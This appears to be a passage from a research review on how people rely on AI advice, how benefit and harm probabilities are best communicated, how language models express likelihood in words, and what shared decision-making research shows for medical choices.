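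The meta-analysis covers few studies of modern chatbots, and *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result. The study paired 23 experienced trivia players with 16 AI systems in a tournament. For some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then made a final decision. Teams with AI did better than either people or AI alone. They failed to take up a correct AI suggestion in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. In 5.5% of the cases where neither the people nor the AI had been right at first, the team still found the right answer, which neither of Schemmer and colleagues' rates would count.

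However, the rate of under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of the AI systems backed a team's wrong answer, though the jump is so large that this percentage and the earlier one may not share a denominator. The AI systems' confidence scores didn't help, because choosing the more confident side in a disagreement worked about as well as chance. The players were experts, and the organisers had designed the questions so that people and AI would have different strengths. Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness has no comparable strength to contribute.

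### When explanations help

Laypeople find it hard to tell good medical answers from bad ones. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, describes three experiments by Shruthi Shekar and her colleagues, each with 100 participants. The researchers took 150 patient questions, with doctors' replies, from an online forum and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write its own replies. Four physicians sorted the AI replies into high and low accuracy. Participants couldn't reliably tell the AI's replies from the doctors'. They rated the accurate AI replies highest, and the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors' replies. They also said they were quite likely to follow the potentially harmful advice in the inaccurate replies.

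Participants rated answers to other people's questions and said what they would intend to do, so nobody acted on the advice. The doctors probably didn't do their best work on a forum, and current models make different mistakes than GPT-3 did. The result still shows that how right an answer sounds to a reader is a poor guide to its accuracy. It doesn't show that participants over-relied by the better definition, because they had little information that would have warned them.

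*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an explanation of the AI's answer supplies the missing information. In the study, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about 10 of them. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the important areas, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from a language model.

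With the bare answer, accuracy rose by 8.6 points when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 points when it was wrong. With written explanations, it rose by 13.4 points and fell by 21.1. The explanations made people more likely to follow the AI in both cases. Heat maps and similar images had effects in between. In a typical misleading case, the explanation for a harmless mole was that one half did not match the other. This sounds like evidence to someone who doesn't know how uneven an ordinary mole can be.

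The explanations still raised overall accuracy, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the bare answer, because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same for a less accurate AI, which is doubtful, written explanations would raise accuracy more than bare answers whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Across all versions, participants were 76% accurate with the AI's help, but would have been 83% accurate if they had always copied it. Judged by accuracy alone, they followed the AI too little, but accuracy gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight, and most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

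Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, and wrong advice barely changed their accuracy. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department (Columbia DBMI) of the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, attributes this to clinical experience. Physicians can check an explanation against what they know, whereas for a layperson the explanation may become part of the evidence. That is plausible, but the physicians also had a harder task, naming the disease from a photograph. Only 11.5% of their first-choice diagnoses were right without help, so there were few correct answers for wrong advice to change. The comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that experience matters, since the students deferred to the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

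The physicians' resistance also seemed to weaken when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgement. With written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when the suggestion came first. But the experiment had eight versions, with only about 19 physicians in each.

An explanation also may not describe how the system reached its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a readable and persuasive explanation can misrepresent the model's decision process and so give users unjustified confidence. In the skin experiment, one model classified the image and a different one wrote the reasons afterwards.

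Explanations help people most when checking them is easier than solving the problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In difficult mazes, easily verified explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers, as did paying people more for being right. This would explain why participants in many other experiments ignore the content of explanations, since checking takes them almost as much effort as doing the task themselves.

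The trivia tournament fits this account, because players can quickly compare a cited clue with the question. Explanations that cited clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports weaker effects from explanations in ordinary language, which raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the small gain probably came from accepting more advice in general. For a medical question, a link to a page the user can understand may be more useful than three fluent paragraphs of reasons.

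### Advice that stops people from looking further

Advice can also make a decision worse even when it is correct. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies a decision-maker who receives advice and then chooses how much more information to gather, which takes time or effort. In the paper's example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who has one of three conditions. Treatment helps a little in mild cases, helps a lot in severe cases and harms patients with the third condition. The AI identifies every severe case and makes no mistakes.

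The table applies their numbers to 1,000 patients. The treatment counts without AI follow from the model's assumption that the doctor investigates exactly as much as is worth the effort.

| Condition | Patients | Value of treating each one | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 300 | +1 | 133 | 0 |
| Treatment does harm | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Severe | 100 | +3 | 86 | 100 |
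| Total value to patients | | | 364 | 300 |

Without the AI, testing patients is worthwhile because it may uncover a severe case, and it also finds many of the mild ones. Once the AI has ruled out the severe condition, a test can reveal at most a mild case worth 1, and treating all the remaining patients would harm two-thirds of them. The doctor therefore stops testing and treats none of them. The severe cases do better, but the mild cases are no longer treated, and outcomes fall by 17.6% overall.

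The doctor is acting rationally. The testing took effort equivalent to 244 points, so stopping it raises the net value from 120 to 300. Whether this is an improvement depends on who makes the effort and who lives with the result. If the doctor saves the effort and the patient lives with the result, the patient loses. A person who consults a chatbot about their own health does both, and in this example would be better off. But Chen and colleagues also construct a case in which advice lowers the net value as well.

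Advice cannot cause this kind of harm when only two conditions are possible, whatever the treatments and their values. It can make one condition more or less likely, but it cannot remove one reason for testing while leaving another condition undiscovered. With more than two possible conditions, better advice doesn't always solve the problem. Chen and colleagues prove that wherever such harmful advice exists, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and only later improves them.

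The result is theoretical and doesn't show how often real advice has this effect. In the party-planning experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, people who chose to look at the AI's plan overlooked the missing step more often, which hints at the effect. A chatbot that correctly tells someone their chest pain is not a heart attack might similarly lead them to stop looking for a treatable cause. No measure of over-reliance would detect this, because the advice was right and the person had good reason to follow it. Researchers would have to record whether people went on to check, test or ask someone else.

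### When the system is more accurate than the user

As AI systems become more accurate, a disagreement becomes stronger evidence that the user is wrong. In the 100 decisions above, the AI was right in 30 of the 45 disagreements, which is odds of 2 to 1. Suppose its accuracy rises from 80% to 95% while the user's stays at 65%. Out of 100 decisions, both might then be right in 63, only the AI in 32, only the user in 2, and neither in 3. The odds that the AI is right in a disagreement would then be 16 to 1.

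To justify overriding the advice, users now need a warning sign that is more than 16 times as common in wrong advice as in right advice. Before, a sign slightly more than twice as common was enough. A feeling that the answer sounds odd might have met the old requirement but probably won't meet the new one. An override that was sensible with an older chatbot can therefore be under-reliance with its successor. Guo and colleagues found nearly this situation in Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, where the AI outperformed people so consistently that even an ideal decision-maker gained little by considering the person's opinion.

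This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If wrongly following the advice would be 20 times as harmful as wrongly rejecting it, a user should still reject advice that has 16 to 1 odds of being right, or at least check it first. That is a reason to get a second opinion before an irreversible operation, even when the advice comes from a system with an excellent record.

Raees and Papangelis hold that relying on everything an accurate system recommends is not appropriate, because the users are merely complying. Under the definition based on what people could have known, complying can be entirely appropriate when users have no way to spot the errors. The disagreement is over whether "appropriate" describes a good choice or a skill. The skill is also worth wanting, because someone who no longer examines advice has no protection when the system is given an unfamiliar kind of case. Ibrahim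 and colleagues worry that people will lose the critical reasoning needed to notice this. These are good reasons to practise checking advice, but they don't make it wise to reject advice that is probably right.

Whether following advice counts as over-reliance also depends on how accurate the model is for this user in this conversation. A model may do very well on written medical cases and still give bad advice to someone who doesn't mention that they have the worst headache of their life.

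More accurate advice also settles only part of many decisions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. If a user strongly dreads the side effect of the preventive medicine in the earlier example, following the recommendation would be over-reliance, even though the advisor had every medical fact right.

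## How people understand stated benefits and harms

People can weigh a benefit against a harm only if they know how likely each one is. Different wordings of the same odds change how large a benefit seems and whether people say they would act on it. Nearly all the evidence is about medical treatments and tests, and most experiments asked people what they would do instead of observing what they did.

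### What a statement of odds contains

"This medicine cuts your risk by 30%" leaves out most of what a person needs to know. They need to know which event itRefers to (any heart attack, or only a fatal one), which group and period the figure covers, what the risk is without the medicine, and how much the medicine changes that risk. A full statement about the invented medicine described earlier would be, "Of 1,000 people like you, 100 will have a heart attack in the next ten years without the medicine, and 70 will have one with it."

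When a statement gives a percentage without saying what it is a percentage of, people make their own assumption. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what that forecast means. Forecasters mean that it rains on 3 in 10 days like tomorrow. Most people chose that meaning in New York, but not in the other four cities. People in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan tended to think it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. A patient could similarly take "a 5% chance of nausea" to mean feeling sick 5% of the time.

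A person's risk without treatment matters most for the decision. The table assumes that the medicine prevents 30% of heart attacks regardless of that risk.

| Heart attacks in ten years without the medicine | Reduction with the medicine | People treated for one to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 0.6 in 100 | 167 |
| 6 in 100 | 1.8 in 100 | 56 |
| 10 in 100 | 3 in 100 | 33 |
| 20 in 100 | 6 in 100 | 17 |

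The claim "30% fewer heart attacks" is true in every row. If the side effect strikes 5 in 100 people regardless of their heart risk, people in the first row have about eight side effects for each heart attack prevented, while people in the last row have fewer than one. A chatbot that gives only the 30% figure leaves out this difference.

### The same benefit in three forms

For the person in the example, whose risk is 10 in 100, "30% fewer heart attacks" is the relative risk reduction and "3 in 100 fewer" is the absolute risk reduction. "33 people treated for one to benefit" is the number needed to treat, which is 1 divided by 0.03.

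Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions*, tested how the way a benefit is stated affects people's choices. They asked 2,978 internet volunteers to imagine having high cholesterol and being offered statins for $50 a month. Participants first rated how bad heart disease, the cost and a daily pill would be for them. Each then saw the benefit in one of six randomly chosen forms, all describing a ten-year risk of 6% and a relative reduction of 30%. Of those who saw the relative reduction, 74% chose the statins. For each of the other five forms, which included the absolute reduction and the number needed to treat, between 51% and 56% of participants did.

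In every group, people who cared more about heart disease than about cost and pills were more likely to accept, so the choices reflected what people wanted. But the relative figure raised acceptance by about 20 percentage points among people with different priorities. According to the researchers' model, someone a quarter of the way up the range of concern about heart disease had a 66% chance of accepting after seeing the relative figure, compared with 63% for someone three-quarters of the way up who saw one of the other forms. Confidence in the decision was about the same in all six groups, so people probably didn't notice the influence. The volunteers were unusually well educated, and the decision was hypothetical.

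Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, published *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* in 2011. The review combined 35 studies. The table shows the average differences between formats, in standard deviations. A positive number means the first format scored higher.

| Comparison | Understanding | How large the benefit seemed | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
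| Relative vs absolute reduction | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Relative reduction vs number needed to treat | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Absolute reduction vs number needed to treat | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

A difference of 0.66 means that about three-quarters of people who saw the relative figure would be more willing to accept the treatment than the average person who saw the absolute one. Health professionals responded much as laypeople did. None of the comparisons measured actual behaviour.

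The review's estimate of the difference in understanding between relative and absolute figures is close to zero, but its interval runs from −0.39 to 0.43, so either form could be moderately easier to understand. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design decision aids, states that relative figures reduce understanding. It also warns that the number needed to treat may make a treatment seem more effective, which is the opposite of Cochrane's result. Both sources report that people understand the number needed to treat poorly, so a chatbot has good reason to avoid it.

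Relative figures are most misleading when an advisor uses one for the benefit and an absolute figure for the harm. Suppose a medicine cuts the share of people who have a heart attack from 10% to 7%, and 5% of people who take it get a side effect. An advisor could accurately say "30% fewer heart attacks, and only 5% of people get the side effect", but a reader may then compare 30 with 5 instead of 3 with 5. A reader who makes that mistake will accept the medicine even if they consider the side effect as bad as a heart attack.

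### What patients and doctors expect

Many people expect too much of treatments before anyone gives them a figure. Hoffmann and Del Mar (2015, *Patients' expectations of the benefits and harms of treatments, screening, and tests*) searched for every study that had measured such expectations and found 35, with 27,323 patients (reported in AJMC, *Patients Overly Optimistic About the Benefits of Treatments Tests Screening*). Participants tended to overestimate the benefit for 88% of the outcomes studied and to underestimate the harm for 67% (reported in Becker's Hospital Review, *Patients overestimate benefits, harm of treatments and screenings*). These are percentages of the outcomes measured, so they don't mean that 88% of patients are too hopeful.

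Clinicians do not do much better. *Clinicians' Expectations of the Benefits and Harms of Treatments, Screening, and Tests* (Hoffmann and Del Mar, 2017) reviewed 48 studies of 13,011 clinicians. Most clinicians correctly estimated only 11% of the benefits and 13% of the harms. Most overestimated 32% of the benefits and underestimated 9%. For harms, most underestimated 34% and overestimated 5%.

People don't always err in the same direction. In a UK survey, *GPs' understanding of the benefits and harms of treatments for long-term conditions*, family doctors overestimated both benefits and harms, perhaps because they see patients who come back with side effects. Someone who asks a doctor to check a chatbot's figures may get another guess unless the doctor looks them up.

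### Natural frequencies

Test results are harder to interpret than treatment effects because they involve percentages of different groups. Suppose that 2% of people with a rash have a serious illness, and that a home test detects 90% of those cases but gives a false alarm to 10% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 people with the rash, 18 of the 20 who are ill would test positive, and so would 98 of the 980 who are not. Only about 16% of the people who test positive are therefore ill, though readers can easily conclude that most of them are.

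Natural frequencies use counts of people to describe the same facts. Of 1,000 people with the rash, 20 have the illness, and 18 of them test positive. Of the 980 without the illness, 98 also test positive. Only 18 of the 116 people who test positive, or about 16%, are ill. The counts make this easier to see because they show that the 90% applies to only 20 people.

Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave doctors problems about diagnostic tests. *Communicating study results to our patients* reports that 1 of 24 answered correctly when the problem used probabilities, and 16 of 24 did when it used natural frequencies. Cochrane's pooled results show that people understood natural frequencies better than percentages, by 0.69 standard deviations, but these results also come only from studies of diagnostic and screening tests.

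The format of the numbers can also change how accurate a test seems. In the trial reported in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, 329 people saw both natural frequencies and a format based on odds. They found the natural frequencies much easier to understand, and they also rated the test as less accurate when it was described with natural frequencies.

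The case for natural frequencies is weaker for treatments. In the statin trial, 86% of people who saw natural frequencies said they understood the information well, compared with 73% to 78% in the other groups. But Carling and colleagues did not test actual understanding, and people who saw natural frequencies accepted the statins about as often as those who saw the other absolute forms.

### Tables, pictures and denominators

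A fact box is a short table that shows the benefits and harms people experience with and without a treatment. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009), in *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms*, showed Americans drug advertisements with either a fact box or the usual small print. In one trial, 72% of people with the box could state the absolute benefit of a statin, compared with 9% of those without it. In a second trial, which compared two heartburn drugs, 68% of people with the box chose the more effective one, compared with 31% without it. These effects are very large, partly because the small print was so bad. A chatbot that already writes clearly would gain less from a box.

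Gigerenzer's group has since produced fact boxes on subjects such as cancer screening. Some include icon arrays, which are grids of small figures with the affected people coloured in. McDowell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (2019) found that a fact box on prostate screening informed men about equally well with or without the icons.

Icon arrays seem most useful when people notice how many people something happens to but ignore how many it could have happened to. Yamagishi (1997) found that students rated a cancer that kills 1,286 in 10,000 people as riskier than one that kills 24.14 in 100, though the second is almost twice as deadly. Garcia-Retamero, Galesic and Gigerenzer (2010) had people judge treatments from treated and untreated groups of different sizes. Many compared only the numbers of deaths, and icon arrays made this error less common. Giving every risk the same denominator, such as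 "in 100", avoids the problem without any drawback. The "1 in 20" style changes the denominator with every risk, and health workers in *From numerical to empathy* estimated probabilities less accurately from it than from "5 in 100", at least in one condition of the experiment.

Understanding a risk better doesn't necessarily change the choice. In *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, women who saw the probabilities of breast cancer treatment as pictures rated the risk of hormone treatment as lower than women who saw no probabilities. The two groups' hypothetical treatment decisions did not differ detectably. This doesn't mean the pictures failed, since some people learn the odds and still want what they wanted before. Chatbots could also draw interactive or animated charts, but there is little evidence that these work better than still ones, as the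 title of *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* indicates.

### Gains and losses

An advisor can also describe the same odds by how many people do well or by how many do badly. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gave better odds of living for five years but carried an immediate risk of death. When the odds were given as survival rates, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when the same odds were given as death rates. Doctors responded much as patients did. "90 of 100 people survive the operation" evidently sounds safer than "10 of 100 die".

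Results since then have been less uniform. *Framing of health information messages*, another Cochrane review from 2011, concluded that framing may have little consistent effect on what people do. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (2026) describes three experiments with a placebo cream. In one, people who read a count of how many users get the side effect put their own chance at 38% on average. People who read the same odds as a percentage, or as the share of users who avoid the side effect, put it at 28% to 30%. The difference could have been due to chance, although the researchers' first experiment had found an effect of framing. A chatbot can avoid choosing one framing by giving both, such as "5 in 100 people get the side effect and 95 don't."

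### What "likely" means

Words such as "likely" spare people arithmetic but mean different things to different people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read a higher chance into the same word when the event is common or its consequences are severe.

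Official definitions can add to the confusion because they give words much lower frequencies than people expect. Under European Commission guidelines, a "common" side effect affects 1% to 10% of people, and a "rare" one affects 0.01% to 0.1%. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which people took "common" to mean 59% on average and "rare" to mean 10%. The invented medicine's side effect, at 5 in 100, would count as "common" on a European leaflet. Someone who read that as 59% could turn down a medicine that might suit them.

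People understand phrases like "very likely" better when a number accompanies them. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) had people in 24 countries read sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very likely" as a chance of at least 90%. Readers tended to interpret the phrases as chances too close to 50%. When the sentence itself included the numerical range, their answers came closer to the official meaning. Once the number is given, the phrase adds little except an opinion about whether the number is large, which the user may not share.

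### Doubt about the number itself

When a small trial leaves the size of a benefit in doubt, a range is more honest than a single figure, but people often dislike unknown odds. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, even when they can choose the winning colour, a preference called ambiguity aversion. It could lead someone to refuse a medicine with an uncertain benefit but accept one with a known benefit of the same average size. But Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), who reviewed the experiments, found that the preference often reverses when the chance of winning is small, so it is hard to predict how people will respond to a range around 3 in 100.

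Stating a range could also reduce trust in an advisor somewhat. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts such as unemployment figures with a numerical range, with a verbal statement that the number was uncertain, or with neither. The range lowered trust in the number only slightly. The verbal statement lowered it more, and also lowered trust in the source. This may be because a vague statement leaves people to guess how large the uncertainty is.

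Later studies have partly supported this reassuring result. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) compared persuasive messages about Covid vaccines and nuclear power with balanced ones that gave benefits, harms and uncertainties. People trusted the balanced messages at least as much. Readers trusted the persuasive message about nuclear power less, but it still won more support for nuclear power. But in three experiments with 6,489 people, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) found that telling people a claim rested on evidence of low or uncertain quality lowered their trust in it and made them use it less in their decisions. Some of that drop is appropriate, because people should rely less on weak evidence. These experiments used public information from institutions, and a range given by a chatbot in a personal conversation may have a different effect.

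### Language models as risk communicators

A chatbot could in principle turn a table of trial results into whichever form suits the user. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested a simpler skill, describing predictions in words. They generated 100 sets of simulated predictions, with likelihoods from 5% to 95% and ten levels of precision. Nine models saw samples from each set and chose one of seven labels for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the estimate was. The scenarios ranged from cancer and floods to restaurant recommendations.

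The researchers scored consistency by how often a model gave the same label to the same data. Their calibration score, which also runs from 0 to 1, measures whether a model's labels rise as the numbers rise, and is lower for models that never use some of the labels. This differs from the usual sense of calibration, which concerns how often an advisor is right.

| Model | Consistency, likelihood | Consistency, uncertainty | Calibration, likelihood | Calibration, uncertainty |
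|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Six small models | 0.45–0.96 | 0.45–0.89 | 0.18–0.70 | 0.07–0.28 |

Most models were fairly consistent but matched words to numbers badly, especially for uncertainty. Giving them the summary figures directly did not help, which suggests that the problem was choosing words, not the statistics. Six of the nine were small models that are easy to run but much weaker than the leading commercial ones, so the poor likelihood scores are weak evidence about the chatbots most people use. GPT-5.4, the only large commercial model tested, also came within 8 percentage points of experts' definitions of the likelihood labels on average.

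GPT-5.4's poor score for uncertainty is more worrying, but the test probably exaggerates the problem. Models lost points for not using the label "completely uncertain", which never fitted because even the least precise predictions were fairly precise. In those predictions, for a likelihood of 50%, 95% of the simulated values would fall between about 36% and 64%. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues instead scored the labels against the spread of the predictions, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

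Models and people interpret "very likely" in much the same way. Jackson and colleagues tested four chatbots from early 2025, which put it at 82% on average, close to the human average of 84%. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) list the phrase at 85% for people and 36% for GPT-4o, but they derived the 36% from how often GPT-4o's answers to science questions were right when it used such phrases. That figure therefore concerns how far to trust the model's confidence in its answers and doesn't show that the model attaches a different meaning to the words.

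People and models disagree more about other words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on eleven expressions of probability and compared the answers with averages from older human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but tended to give higher numbers. So a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may picture a lower risk than the model's figure for that word. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at 51% and people at 37%. Jackson and colleagues found the opposite in medical questions, where chatbots put "possible" at 30% and people at 43%, so the direction of the gap may depend on the model and the setting.

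Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a word and, in a separate query, turn the word back into a number. GPT-5.5's final number was 4.5 points away from the original on average. Four small models did worse than they would have by answering 50 every time.

The chatbots that Jackson and colleagues tested often left out the numbers that would clarify verbal descriptions of risk. When asked in ordinary language what a word such as "common" meant for a medical risk, ChatGPT gave no figure 94% of the time. Claude, which gave figures most often, gave none 31% of the time. The chatbots gave figures less often when the condition was serious or the question sounded anxious. When the researchers instructed them to give a number, the chatbots put "common" at 36% on average, far above the official maximum of 10%. A user worried about a side effect would do better to ask how many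 people in that drug's trials had it.

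## What shared decision-making research adds

Even with clear odds, whether the preventive medicine in the earlier example is worth taking depends on how much the user minds the side effect. In shared decision-making, an expert explains the options and their odds, the person says what matters to them, and they choose together. Doctors have discussed the idea since at least 1982, and researchers have tested tools for it in more than 200 trials.

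### Between consent and being left alone

People can consent to a treatment without sharing in the decision. A doctor who has already chosen a medicine can explain its benefits and harms, answer questions and get free and informed consent. Even if the doctor also lists the alternatives, as the law often requires, the patient is responding to a proposal the doctor made without asking what the patient wanted. Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Decision Making*, argue that doctors should both inform patients and act on their informed preferences, meaning what patients want after understanding the options.

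A doctor can fail a patient by handing over a table of odds and leaving the patient to choose. Elwyn and colleagues warn that patients may feel abandoned if they have to take all the responsibility. In a shared decision, the doctor helps the patient think through the options and can still recommend one, but only after hearing what matters to the patient. A chatbot that lists pros and cons and then tells the user the choice is personal doesn't provide this help.

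### The three-talk model

*A three-talk model for shared decision making* (Elwyn, Durand and colleagues, 2017) divides the process into team talk, option talk and decision talk. The medicine example shows what each involves.

In team talk, the advisor explains that there is a choice, offers support and asks about the person's goals. A chatbot might tell the user that taking the medicine and not taking it are both reasonable, and ask what they most want to avoid over the next ten years.

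In option talk, the chatbot compares the alternatives. It tells the user how many people out of 1,000 like them would have heart attacks, and how many would have side effects, with and without the medicine. It adds that it is only 80% confident that the user belongs to the group that benefits. If a test could settle this, having the test first is a third option.

Decision talk is about what the person wants, now that they know the odds. Few people could put a number on how bad the side effect is compared with a heart attack (the *h* of the earlier example), so the chatbot could ask a question they can answer: "If you knew the medicine worked for people like you, would you accept 50 people getting the side effect to prevent 30 heart attacks?" Someone who says no has an *h* above 0.6 and should decline the medicine without a test. Someone who says yes would gain from a cheap and accurate test.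 If no such test exists, the chatbot can ask again with 24 heart attacks instead of 30, to allow for its own doubt. Someone who says yes again should take the medicine.

The conversation can move back and forth between the three talks and may take more than one visit. Elwyn and colleagues note in the 2012 paper that people often want time to think and to talk to family or friends.

The evidence for the model is mostly professional opinion. The 2017 version was developed from comments by 19 specialists, an online survey of 153 people, only seven of whom described themselves as patients, and a survey of 316 doctors. Of the doctors, 59% agreed that the model could be helpful in practice, but this doesn't show that patients make better decisions when doctors use it.

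Doctors may also concentrate on the part of shared decision-making they know best. *How shared is decision‐making in multidisciplinary tumour conferences with patient participation?* classifies what people said in meetings where cancer specialists discussed a case with the patient present. Option talk made up 78% of the remarks that fitted the model, decision talk 17% and team talk 5%. The specialists told patients that the final decision was theirs, but did not explicitly invite them to join the discussion and usually named only one or two options.

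### When no option is best for everyone

A decision is preference-sensitive when the best option depends on what the person values. Whether to take the preventive medicine is an example, since a user with an *h* of 0.3 should take it and a user with an *h* of 0.7 should not, though both face the same odds. Going to hospital with a sudden, extremely severe headache is not preference-sensitive, because almost anyone who understood the danger would go.

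The share of people who accept the advice is the wrong measure of success for a preference-sensitive decision. Suppose a chatbot recommends the medicine to 100 users, and taking it is the better choice for 55 of them. After a bare recommendation, 80 accept, including 50 of the 55. After a conversation about what they value, only 60 accept, again including 50 of the 55. Acceptance has fallen by a quarter, but the number of users whose choice suits them has risen from 65 to 85, so a company that judged its chatbot by acceptance would choose the worse version.

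People can disagree about how many decisions are preference-sensitive. Elwyn and colleagues point out in the 2017 paper that the answer depends partly on how much weight one gives to individual preferences. For example, a doctor who thinks preventing heart attacks matters more than any side effect will see only one correct answer, even when the patient sees a choice.

### What decision aids change

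A decision aid is a pamphlet, video or website that explains the options and the benefits and harms of each, and helps people work out what matters most to them. The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), covers 209 randomised trials involving 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. The table gives its main results. "Certainty" is the reviewers' rating of how far to trust each one.

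| Outcome | Decision aid compared with usual care | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the odds | 1.94 times as many people | 25 | High |
| Choice that matches informed values | 1.75 times as many people | 21 | Moderate |
| Decisional conflict from feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | 58 | High |
| Decisional conflict from unclear values | 7.9 points lower | 55 | High |
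| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 21 | High |
| Regret about the decision | No detectable difference | 22 | High |

There is good evidence that decision aids produce large improvements in patients' knowledge and understanding of the odds compared with usual care. But "usual care" sometimes meant general information and sometimes nothing, so an aid would probably add less for patients whose doctors already explain things well.

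The result for matching choices to values matters most because it is closest to the purpose of shared decision-making. If 40 in 100 people chose in line with their values under usual care, the estimated ratio of 1.75 would raise that to 70, with an interval from about 58 to 85. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* rates confidence in this estimate as only moderate because just 21 of the 209 trials contributed to it. The match between choices and values is also harder to measure than knowledge, since researchers must first find out what each person values.

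Decision aids didn't reduce regret. But regret is a poor test of whether a decision was sound, because someone who declines the medicine for good reasons and then has a heart attack may still regret the choice. Regret didn't increase either, which is some evidence against the worry that people who take a larger part in a decision will blame themselves more later.

The table has no row for uptake because the review's main results give no overall effect on how many people accept treatment. An average across 71 decisions would mean little, since a good aid might lead fewer people to have surgery and more to start insulin. In 2012, Elwyn and colleagues cited an earlier edition of the review, which covered 86 trials, as finding that informed patients often choose more conservative treatment. This fits the evidence that patients tend to overestimate benefits and underestimate harms. But a change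 in uptake in either direction is not in itself a success.

The trials have not settled whether shared decisions make patients more likely to keep to their treatment. *From consultation to choice* reports an argument that they do, but Stacey and colleagues call for more studies. Some doctors object that they lack the time, but using a decision aid during the consultation added only a minute and a half on average, and using one beforehand made no detectable difference to its length.

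### Patients who want the doctor to decide

Some doctors object that patients don't want this role. The best-known studies ask people how they would like to divide the decision with their doctor. *Psychosocial barriers and cultural contexts in chemotherapy decision-making*, a study of lung cancer patients in China, cites a US survey in which 39% of cancer patients preferred an "actively cooperative" role and 34% preferred to decide jointly. About a quarter wanted some other arrangement. These are the stated preferences of US cancer patients, so they are weak evidence of what someone asking a chatbot about a rash would want.

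People may also change their minds about the role once they understand it. Elwyn and colleagues (2012) acknowledge that some patients at first decline responsibility, or are unsettled to learn that there are several options and none is clearly best. In the Cochrane review, decision aids cut the share of people who left the decision to the clinician by 28%. This suggests that some patients are passive because they lack the information to take part, although people who dislike making medical decisions may be less likely to join a trial about them.

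Even a patient who wants the doctor to choose has a reason to want their values heard. Suppose a patient with an *h* of 0.7 tells the doctor, "You decide." If the doctor recommends the medicine without asking about the side effect, the patient gets the wrong treatment, however good the doctor's medical knowledge. A doctor who asks first can still choose the right treatment for them. Elwyn and colleagues (2017) similarly write that patients may want to know about the options without taking the whole responsibility.

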